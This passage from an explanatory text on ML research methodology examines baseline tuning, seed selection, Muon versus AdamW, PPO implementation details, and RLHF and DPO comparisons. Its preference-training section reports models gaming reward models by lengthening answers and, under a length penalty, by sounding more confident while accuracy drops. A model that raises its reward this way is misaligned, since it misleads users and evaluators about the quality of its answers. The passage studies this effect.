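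Neither counting nor prediction won consistently after both were tuned on separate data. Counting was slightly better on average at judging word similarity when the methods used two or five neighbouring words on each side. Prediction kept a clear lead on one test of grammatical analogies (*good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*), where word2vec's algorithm answered about 64 per cent correctly and the best counting method about 54. The paper attributed this remaining lead to how the algorithm treats function words, but labelled the explanation a conjecture.

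So the original gain was partly real, but much of it came from components that nobody had listed as components.

### The best of ten runs

Even with perfect settings, chance can produce a gain. Suppose a new method has no effect, so its scores and the baseline's follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Researchers run the baseline once, but they run their method with ten seeds and report the best score.

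If F(x) is the probability that one run scores below x, the probability that all n runs do is F(x)ⁿ. Writing f for the density of the scores, the expected best score is

E[best of n] = ∫ x · n f(x) F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) calculate in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* that, for a normal distribution, the expected best result lies 1.163 standard deviations above the mean for five runs and 1.539 for ten. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a useless method reported as the best of ten runs therefore appears to gain about 0.8 points (1.539 × 0.5). It also beats a single baseline run ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best.

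An ablation table can repeat the error by comparing the best run of the full system with a single run of each reduced version. Removing a useless component will then seem to make the result about 0.8 points worse. Every component will look necessary, and the authors may go on to explain why each one helps.

Choosing the best run on validation data and reporting its score on separate test data reduces the bias. If the validation and test scores have correlation ρ, the expected gain becomes 1.539 × ρ × 0.5, or about 0.4 points when ρ is 0.5. In some of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments, the correlation was close to zero, so picking the run with the best validation score barely improved the test score.

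They accept that the best run can be the right result to report, since engineers often train several copies of a model and deploy the best. But researchers then have to state the number of runs and use the same number for both methods, and few papers at the time gave enough information to check this. Of 194 papers at ICLR 2017, a leading machine learning conference, only 11 mentioned any of the usual terms for hypothesis testing.

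Lucky seeds and better settings need different checks. If ten runs differ only in their seeds, repeating the best one with new seeds will usually show that its score was lucky. Melis and colleagues did this and found that their selected models had been about one standard deviation better on validation data than the average rerun, far too little to explain the larger gaps in their table. If the ten runs have different learning rates, the best score may hold up on every rerun. The gain is then reproducible but still isn't evidence for the method, and only a similar search for the baseline will remove it.

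### Optimizers that promised to halve the cost

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's parameters. For years nearly everyone trained language models with AdamW, which updates each parameter w by

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε) − ηλw

Here η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, ε is a tiny constant, and λ sets the weight decay. AdamW treats every parameter separately, but some newer optimizers work on a whole weight matrix at once. Muon, the best known of these, takes the averaged gradient matrix M = UΣVᵀ and uses approximately UVᵀ as the update. Σ contains the strengths of the different directions in M, so dropping it gives them all equal strength. The usual explanation for Muon's speed is that this stops a few strong directions from dominating each step.

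Papers proposing new optimizers typically claimed that these reached the same loss 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned every optimizer separately for the smaller models, changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeating until no change helped. They used those results to predict good settings for the largest models. They measured speed-up as the amount of data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer used.

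No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as tuned AdamW. The matrix-based ones, including Muon and SOAP, were roughly 1.3 times as fast on models with up to half a billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that largest size, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on other tasks. With the most training data, its average score over ten benchmarks was 66.98, against 67.15 for AdamW.

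Much of the difference between the published speedups and those Wen and colleagues measured came from the AdamW baseline. Many of the earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 language model. Raising the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, as large a speedup as most of the papers had claimed for their new optimizers. The SOAP paper was among the few that had tuned the baseline separately, and its claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

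Using identical settings for two optimizers makes a comparison unfair when they work best with different ones. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Comparing optimizers before training ends can also mislead, because their loss curves may cross as the learning rate falls near the end.

### Does the advantage really shrink with size?

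The decline from 1.3 to 1.1 suggested that matrix-based optimizers would be of little use for large models. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied that unequal tuning can also hurt the new method. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters and used theory and small experiments to decide how its settings should change with size. Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer then stayed near 1.4 times AdamW's efficiency up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the settings were held constant as models grew, the advantage quickly disappeared.

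Weight decay seems to be a large part of the disagreement. In the AdamW formula, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Qiu and colleagues found that this fraction should fall as the network gets wider. AdamW's best learning rate falls with width, so a constant λ works well. The best learning rate for most matrices trained with Muon hardly changes with width, so a constant λ leaves the shrinkage too strong in larger models. The 2025 benchmark re-tuned only Muon's learning rate as the models grew, because one value for each of the other settings had seemed good enough in the smaller ones.

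The benchmark's lead author has since moved towards this view. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, link the shrinking gains to constant weight decay and replace it with a rule that fixes the overall size of each weight matrix. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gained about 10 per cent over AdamW, while the modified version gained 20 to 30 per cent. They also report a lower loss than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but they chose the settings for both runs by hand, a practice the first paper had warned against.

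These ratios are very sensitive to small tuning errors because loss falls slowly as computation increases. By the estimate Qiu and colleagues use, lowering loss by 2 per cent takes about 40 per cent more computation. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore create an apparent speed-up of 1.4 times or hide a real one.

The pessimistic extrapolation has not held for larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, reports lower loss with Muon than with AdamW on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Chinese developers have used Muon to train Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The NVIDIA comparison is less controlled than the smaller ones because the researchers carried learning rates over between optimizers by matching update sizes, without a separate search for each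 optimizer. The benchmark results were also mixed. On the 72-billion-parameter model, Muon led by 4.5 points in coding and trailed by about 3 in mathematics.

### Gains that survive equal tuning

Muon is a reasonable example of a new method that does beat a tuned baseline. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared it with AdamW on two small language models and two image-recognition tasks. They tried 23 candidate settings per optimizer on each task, then trained the best candidate with five seeds, pairing runs that started from the same random values. They looked at the test data only after fixing everything else. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs, and the average reduction on the language models was 5 to 7 per cent.

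Comparing two methods as the number of trials grows can show whether a gain comes from unequal tuning, because such a gain shrinks as the baseline gets more trials, while a real one levels off above zero. With one setting picked at random from each optimizer's 23 candidates, AdamW fell short of its own best validation result by 7.5 per cent on average, and Muon by 13.7 per cent. With ten settings to choose from, both shortfalls were below 1 per cent. More trials from the same candidates would hardly have changed the comparison, so Muon's lead was not due to an undertuned baseline. Someone who could try only one setting might still do better with AdamW. The test is limited because the 23 candidates may cover the useful range better for one optimizer than for the other, and because the settings were chosen using a single seed.

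Researchers need to state what they hold equal, even in a well-tuned comparison. Akhtar and colleagues gave Muon and AdamW the same amount of data. Muon's extra matrix calculations took more than half of its training time, and when both optimizers had the same amount of time instead, AdamW did better on the language models. They used a basic implementation on one processor, and others report a much smaller slowdown with large models and faster code.

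Muon's lead over AdamW may also depend on what happens after the initial training. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once the initial training used enough data, models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower data. Larger models needed less data per parameter for AdamW to overtake Muon. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026), however, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on eight times the standard amount of data, scored 33.8 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems when Muon was used for both stages, against 27.8 for AdamW. The reversal may begin only beyond that amount of data, or it may depend on the kind of fine-tuning.

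Muon's gain survives tuning, so it needs an explanation, and some of the evidence concerns Muon's equalizing step. Khona and colleagues replaced the usual approximation of UVᵀ with an exact calculation and got a slightly lower loss. Akhtar and colleagues made the approximation cruder and got a slightly worse result, though with only one seed. Both results suggest that equalizing contributes to the gain, but they do not show that it helps by keeping strong directions from dominating. Khona and colleagues hypothesize that Muon has a particular advantage with very large batches because AdamW's running average of squared gradients becomes unreliable when the gradients contain little noise.

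## PPO and its unreported implementation details

Researchers at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in 2017, and it later became a standard way to train language models. Much of its gain over its baseline came from components that the baseline lacked and the PPO paper barely mentioned, as was also the case with the word-embedding program word2vec.

### How PPO limits each update

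PPO is a reinforcement learning method, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A common test is to make a simulated robot walk or hop. The system learns a policy, which gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in the current state s. A basic policy gradient method runs the policy and estimates the advantage Â of each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. Training then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

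The estimates come from the old policy's behaviour, so they are reliable only while the new policy stays close to the old one. Taking many training steps on the same data often changes the policy so much that it performs far worse.

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), sets an explicit limit on the change. It compares the two policies through the probability ratio

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

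and solves the problem

maximize E[rÂ] subject to E[KL(π_old, π_new)] ≤ δ

where E is an average over the collected data. The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) proves that a related procedure, with a penalty on the largest divergence in any state, never makes the policy worse. TRPO itself is a practical approximation to that procedure.

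Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted TRPO's reliability from a simpler calculation. PPO drops the constraint and maximizes

L = E[min(rÂ, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â)]

where the clip function moves r to the nearest end of the interval if it lies outside. Take ε = 0.2 and an action with an old probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 2. Raising its probability to 0.12 raises this term from 2 to 2.4, but going on to 0.15 gains nothing more. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has drifted up to 0.15, the minimum picks −3 over −2.4, so training can still correct the mistake.

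Clipping is meant to make learning stable by keeping each update small. The original ablation seemed to support this explanation strongly. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that an untrained policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. The average without clipping was negative because the trained policy did much worse than an untrained one on one task. PPO also beat TRPO on almost every task.

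### Nine details in the code

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, compared OpenAI's public PPO code with the published description. (The group included Santurkar and Tsipras, who had tested the explanation of batch normalization.) They found nine "code-level optimizations" that the PPO paper hardly described, if at all, and that the TRPO baseline lacked:

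- four that rescale or cap the inputs: dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, capping rewards, normalizing observations of the robot's state, and capping those observations
- two in the networks: a special choice of starting weights, and tanh units
- three in the training procedure: lowering the learning rate over time, capping the size of the gradient, and clipping the updates of the value network, which predicts future reward and helps to estimate advantages

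The tanh units do appear in the PPO paper's description of its experiments. None of the nine implementation details depends on PPO's central idea, and most could be added directly to TRPO.

Because of computing limits, Engstrom and colleagues ran the full ablation on only four of the details: reward scaling, weight initialization, learning rate annealing and value clipping. They trained PPO with all 16 combinations on two tasks, using five seeds and a separate learning rate search each time. PPO reached its highest rewards only when the first three details were switched on.

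### Crossing the algorithm with the details

This ablation shows that the details help PPO, but not why PPO beat TRPO. If the details did not help TRPO, PPO's lead could still come from its algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also trained TRPO with the details, so that they had tested each algorithm both with and without them. An experiment that tests every combination of options is called a factorial design. Each score below is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

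| Task | TRPO | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between plain TRPO and PPO with the details, so it changes the algorithm and the details at once. On Hopper, PPO leads this comparison by 470 points. Adding the details to TRPO first gains 423 points, and then switching to PPO gains the other 47. Switching the algorithm first gains 99 points, and then adding the details gains 371. Averaged over the two orders, as for components A and B earlier, the details account for about 84 per cent of PPO's lead on Hopper and 81 per cent on Walker2d. On Humanoid, TRPO with the details beats PPO with the details by 224 points, so the details account for more than the whole lead.

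The table also shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the other. On Walker2d, the details raised PPO's score by 557 points and TRPO's by 259, but on Humanoid they raised PPO's by 132 and TRPO's by 444. An ablation of PPO alone would have shown only the PPO gains.

Engstrom and colleagues overstated their results when they concluded that the choice of algorithm made no significant difference once the details were the same. With the details in place, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for PPO and TRPO do not overlap on Walker2d, where PPO was better, or on Humanoid, where it was worse. The algorithm seems to matter, but neither PPO nor TRPO is better in general.

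The tuning was also unequal. PPO used the fixed set of details from OpenAI's code, while the search for TRPO's settings could choose among those details and vary the KL limit during training. This wider search may explain some of TRPO's lead on Humanoid.

### PPO without clipping

Engstrom and colleagues then removed clipping, kept the details, and tuned the result.

| Task | PPO | PPO without clipping |
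|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 | 2,867 |
| Hopper | 2,513 | 2,371 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 |

Unclipped PPO did about as well as the full algorithm on Humanoid, slightly worse on Hopper and clearly worse, by 13 per cent, on Walker2d. It still had a higher average on every task than clipped PPO without the implementation details. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that PPO without clipping performs "indistinguishably from the full algorithm", which is not true on Walker2d.

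Tuning probably explains most of the contrast with the −0.39 reported in 2017. The original ablation searched over the clipping range but held the other settings fixed. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the unclipped version separately and chose policy learning rates five to seven and a half times lower than for full PPO. A lower learning rate also keeps updates small, so it may have partly substituted for clipping. However, the two studies used different sets of tasks, and the task that produced the very negative score in 2017 was not among the three used in 2020.

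They also measured the size of the updates, the proposed mediator. Clipping cannot affect the first step on a new batch, because the old and new policies are still identical and every probability ratio is 1. After that, it removes the incentive to move past the limit but does not pull the policy back, so a single large step can overshoot. On Humanoid, the largest ratio in each update regularly exceeded 1 + ε, with or without the implementation details. The maximum is a strict measure, since one action among thousands can exceed the limit. The average KL divergence stayed small, but its pattern depended on the details. It rose during training without them, whereas with them it peaked halfway and then fell.

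So the idea that learning needs small updates survives these experiments better than the idea that clipping is what keeps them small.

*What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020), a larger study from Google, implemented more than 50 such choices in one framework and trained over 250,000 agents. It concluded that papers rarely discuss these choices at length, which makes progress hard to attribute. The lesson has since entered teaching material such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, which states that "the implementation is part of the algorithm".

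### Clipping in language models

When researchers apply PPO to a language model, the model is the policy and each token it generates is an action. It usually receives a reward only after completing its answer. One of the main uses of PPO here is RLHF, which trains a model to score well under a reward model fitted to human preferences.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that PPO's safeguards suit robots that learn from scratch, whereas a language model starts out competent and changes slowly. In its RLHF experiments with models of about 7 billion parameters, clipping took effect less than 5 per cent of the time in an average batch. Removing it either slightly improved the reward or made no difference.

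They also found that simpler methods beat PPO. On a summarization task, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 67.6 per cent of the time, and those from a plain policy gradient did so 70.4 per cent of the time. On a dialogue task with a Llama model, the figures were 32.0 and 52.3 per cent. PPO's dialogue answers averaged about 16 tokens, against 39 for the plain policy gradient, so a poor PPO run may account for part of the gap on that task.

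Later work shows that clipping can matter a great deal in other settings. Many reasoning models learn from tasks whose answers a program can check, often with a variant of PPO called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to each question and computes the advantage of an answer with reward R as

Â = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

The ratio r plays two roles in this training, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, removed them one at a time. The contribution of one token to the gradient is

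c · Â · r · ∇log π_new

Here c is 0 if clipping blocks the token and 1 otherwise, and r corrects for the data having come from the old policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle, with two updates per batch of answers. Replacing r with 1 made little difference, but removing the clipping made GRPO unstable. In Dr. GRPO, a version that does not divide by the standard deviation, removing clipping hardly mattered over 300 steps (a final reward of 0.73 against 0.74). They attribute this to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates.

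With only one update per batch, the probability ratio r is always 1, so clipping never acts. GRPO trained this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Ignoring answers to which the model already gave a very high probability, about 0.86 or more per token, prevented the collapse. Ignoring the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the choice of answers mattered, not just the number.

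These findings need not contradict the 2024 results. RLHF normally includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, and Zhang and colleagues mostly trained without one. In their set-up, a version with neither the ratio nor clipping collapsed, but a strong enough KL penalty stabilized it. The penalty may have made clipping unnecessary in the 2024 experiments.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) agrees that updates should be small but argues that the probability ratio measures their size poorly. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping applies, although less than 1 per cent of the total probability has moved. If a common token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19 per cent has moved, but the ratio is about 0.81, which is within the usual limits. The paper's alternative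 limits an estimate of the divergence between the old and new policies, and it trained more stably than GRPO.

### Which published tricks hold up

By 2025, papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning were making conflicting recommendations about the same formulas. Dr. GRPO removes GRPO's division by the standard deviation. GRPO weights every answer equally in the loss, while DAPO, another variant, weights every token equally. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested such tricks in a single framework, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. These included base models, which had only initial training, and aligned models, which had been trained further. Most of the tricks helped only under some conditions.

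| Trick | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping limit above 1.2 | Aligned models | Base models: little effect on the variety of answers, and lower accuracy |
| Equal weight for every token | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did better with equal weight for every answer |
| Ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | Limit of 8,000 tokens | Limit of 20,000 tokens: much smaller benefit |
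| Not dividing by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems: little difference |

For the last row, Liu and colleagues tested the explanation. When nearly all answers earn the same reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is small, and dividing by it inflates the updates. In a group of eight answers with seven correct, the wrong one gets an advantage of about −2.6, compared with −1 when four are correct. Liu and colleagues found that during training the standard deviation fell quickly on easy problems and stayed high on hard ones. Removing the division helped only on the easy ones, as the explanation predicts.

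Other explanations in the paper have less support. Clipping acted on only about 0.3 per cent of tokens in base models, which explains why raising the limit did little to the variety of their outputs, but not why it lowered their accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that aligned models do better with equal weight per answer because they already reason well and do not need the correction, but they did not test this separately.

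They then combined the plain PPO loss with two of the tricks that had worked on base models. One gives every token equal weight, and the other computes advantages using the group's mean but the whole batch's standard deviation. The combination beat both GRPO and the more elaborate DAPO on base models. All the models came from one family, and the published configuration lists a single seed.

A hidden difference in set-up may explain another contradiction. One group reported gains from training only on tokens the model was uncertain about, and another reported gains from limiting the influence of improbable tokens, which are often the same ones. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) points out that the first group made 16 updates per batch and the second made 2. Improbable tokens contribute the largest gradients when there are few updates, but with many updates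 their ratios spread so widely that clipping removes much of their contribution, and probable tokens dominate. Measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model showed this reversal. Another factorial experiment, with both tricks at both numbers of updates, would test the explanation directly.

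## Preference training: answer length and loss functions

Developers train language models on human preferences using PPO and several simpler methods that came after it. People often prefer the trained model's answers. In 2023, researchers got gains about as large from a reward based only on answer length, which challenges the usual explanation that the model has learned what people value.

### From preference pairs to a reward

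RLHF begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. It then takes three steps:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Each choice gives a preference pair, which consists of a preferred answer and a rejected one.
2. Developers train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer y to a prompt x a score R(x, y). They fit the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts which one people chose.
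3. PPO or a similar method trains the language model to write answers that score highly, while a KL penalty keeps it close to the model it started from.

The second step usually assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent. The third step maximizes the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

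The third step favours answers that score highly, for whatever reason. If the reward model has learned to recognize clear and correct answers, the language model should learn to write them. But if preferred answers also tend to be longer, the reward model may have learned to give longer answers higher scores, and the language model can then raise its score just by writing more.

### A reward for length alone

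Several groups had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, but most had dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated how much of RLHF's gain longer answers could explain. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings. WebGPT contains general questions with human preferences, Stack contains technical questions with preferences inferred from users' votes, and RLCD contains dialogues for which a language model wrote both the better and the worse answers.

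| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight answers, without PPO | 48% | 57% | 52% |

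The win rates show how often a panel of AI judges preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

To estimate the share of the reward gain not due to length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each group. If the rewards within every group stayed the same, and the average rose only because more answers were longer, the whole gain would count as due to length. The 2 per cent for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which gave more overlap, the share was 15 per cent. The share was also low on RLCD, at 19 per cent, but was 57 per cent on Stack, where the answers had started close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

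The stronger test replaced the learned reward model with the formula

R(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

which is highest when an answer reaches a target length L. PPO with this reward won about as often as PPO with the learned reward in all three settings. The gains in win rate therefore did not require a learned model of human preferences.

Length alone does not explain the judges' preferences on WebGPT, so something else must also have changed during training. The length reward raised the average length only from 100 to 118 tokens, yet the model won 56 per cent of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent, while using the length reward without a KL penalty gave 167 tokens and won 53 per cent. Singhal and colleagues hypothesise that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to lengthen its answers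 by being more descriptive. This explanation is post hoc, and testing it would require measuring how descriptive the answers were.

### Attempts to counter length

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the answers from growing. They strengthened the KL penalty, added a length penalty, left long answers out of training, or rescaled the rewards. Most of these changes gave shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but the answers were still longer than before training, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. In some settings, training with a length penalty or without long answers did not raise the reward at all.

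Changing the preference data had more varied effects. Always choosing the longer answer would match 56 per cent of the preferences in WebGPT, 60 per cent in Stack and 63 per cent in RLCD. The researchers removed pairs until the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy then fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length after balancing.

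On Stack, balancing worked well. The language model's answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before preference training, and they beat those from ordinary PPO 57 per cent of the time. Preference training can therefore teach something other than length, at least when the reward model can learn it from the data.

### Length-controlled evaluation

These results also cast doubt on benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval, one of the most popular, has a model answer 805 instructions and reports how often a GPT-4 judge prefers its answers to those of a fixed baseline. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline model won 50 per cent of comparisons against itself, 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible, and 22.9 per cent when asked to be concise.

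They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's decisions from three terms:

P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ tanh(d/s) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function makes each extra word count for less as the difference grows. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. This estimates how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

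With the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 per cent when its answers were concise to 51.6 per cent when they were detailed. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, this increase fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Open models trained with RLHF dropped furthest.

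The correction for length may remove credit that a model arguably deserves. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* presents experiments in which length influenced AI judges because longer answers contained more information, some of which may be useful to the reader.

### Length in newer models

Answers still grow in some recent training runs. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), RLHF with GRPO, the PPO variant that compares answers within a group, doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method that rescales the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on a chat benchmark from 77.2 to 92.8, so this model could improve substantially without giving longer answers.

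Efforts to remove a reward model's bias toward long answers can also reverse it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured how often five reward models preferred a correct answer to a wrong one on school mathematics problems, both when the correct answer was concise and when it was wordy. Length affected all five models. An older model favoured wordy answers, but several newer ones penalized them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Developers had trained the newer models on data selected to remove the preference for length.

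A length penalty can have other side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with no length penalty, a weaker one and a stronger one, using four seeds for each. With the stronger penalty, answers fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

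Lamparth and colleagues explain that the model could no longer earn reward through length, so it earned more by sounding confident. This fits earlier findings that reward models score confident answers higher, but the experiment varied only the length penalty. Separately removing the reward for confidence would show whether accuracy recovers. They also reviewed 30 published studies of ways to reduce such biases, and none reported enough measurements to rule out the possibility that one bias had replaced another.

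### DPO and the defects its variants address

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For any reward r, the RLHF objective with a KL penalty of strength β has an exact best policy,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model, known as the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

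r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the formula for preferences. Writing y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, this leaves a loss that needs only the two language models:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), this correspondence between policies and rewards lets developers train a model directly to satisfy human preferences. The paper reports results similar to or better than those of PPO-based methods, with almost no tuning. Unlike many explanations of why a method works, this one has a derivation. But the derivation describes the best possible policy, and training on a limited set of preference pairs may produce a different one.

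Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, with β = 0.1. The loss starts at 0.693. If training moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.05, the loss falls to 0.626. If it moves them to 0.2 and 0.01, the loss falls to 0.616, although the preferred answer is half as likely as before. Most of the probability is then on other answers, which nobody has judged. Cho and colleagues also observed this imbalance when training a real language model.

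By early 2025, researchers had proposed hundreds of modifications, according to *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025). Three of them show the range of problems that the designers had in mind:

- DPOP adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.
- IPO aims to prevent overfitting. DPO always gains something from widening the gap between the two answers, while IPO uses a squared loss that is lowest when the gap reaches a set size.
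- SimPO addresses length. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that this encourages longer answers when the preferred ones are usually longer. SimPO uses the average per token. It also drops the reference model and requires the preferred answer to lead by a margin γ.

These are descriptions of how each method is meant to work, and a higher benchmark score alone would not confirm that it works that way. The scores are also hard to compare because the original papers used different models, data and tests.

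### Twenty losses under the same conditions

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives in a single code base. Each method trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with five seeds. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score was accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems.

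| Method | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

ORPO, the highest scorer, combines ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers with a preference term. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if two methods were equally good. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 19 independent tests would have a 62 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0026. Only SimPO's result met this threshold, and SimPO was worse than DPO. Li concludes that changing the loss function brings negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

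The data do not support such a strong conclusion, because missing a strict threshold does not show that there is no effect. Li's averages and spreads give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.3 to 6.9 points for ORPO's lead over DPO. With five seeds and that much variation between runs, ORPO would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to pass. Li says the design had an 80 per cent chance of detecting effects of 0.8 standard deviations, but ORPO's lead was 2.5 standard deviations and still missed the threshold. Even at the ordinary 0.05 threshold, an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations requires about 25 seeds per method.

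However, ORPO's lead probably overstates its advantage, because it is the best of 19 results. If all the alternatives were equally good and their scores varied as much between seeds as DPO's did, the highest score would be expected to exceed the group's mean by nearly 2 points through chance alone.

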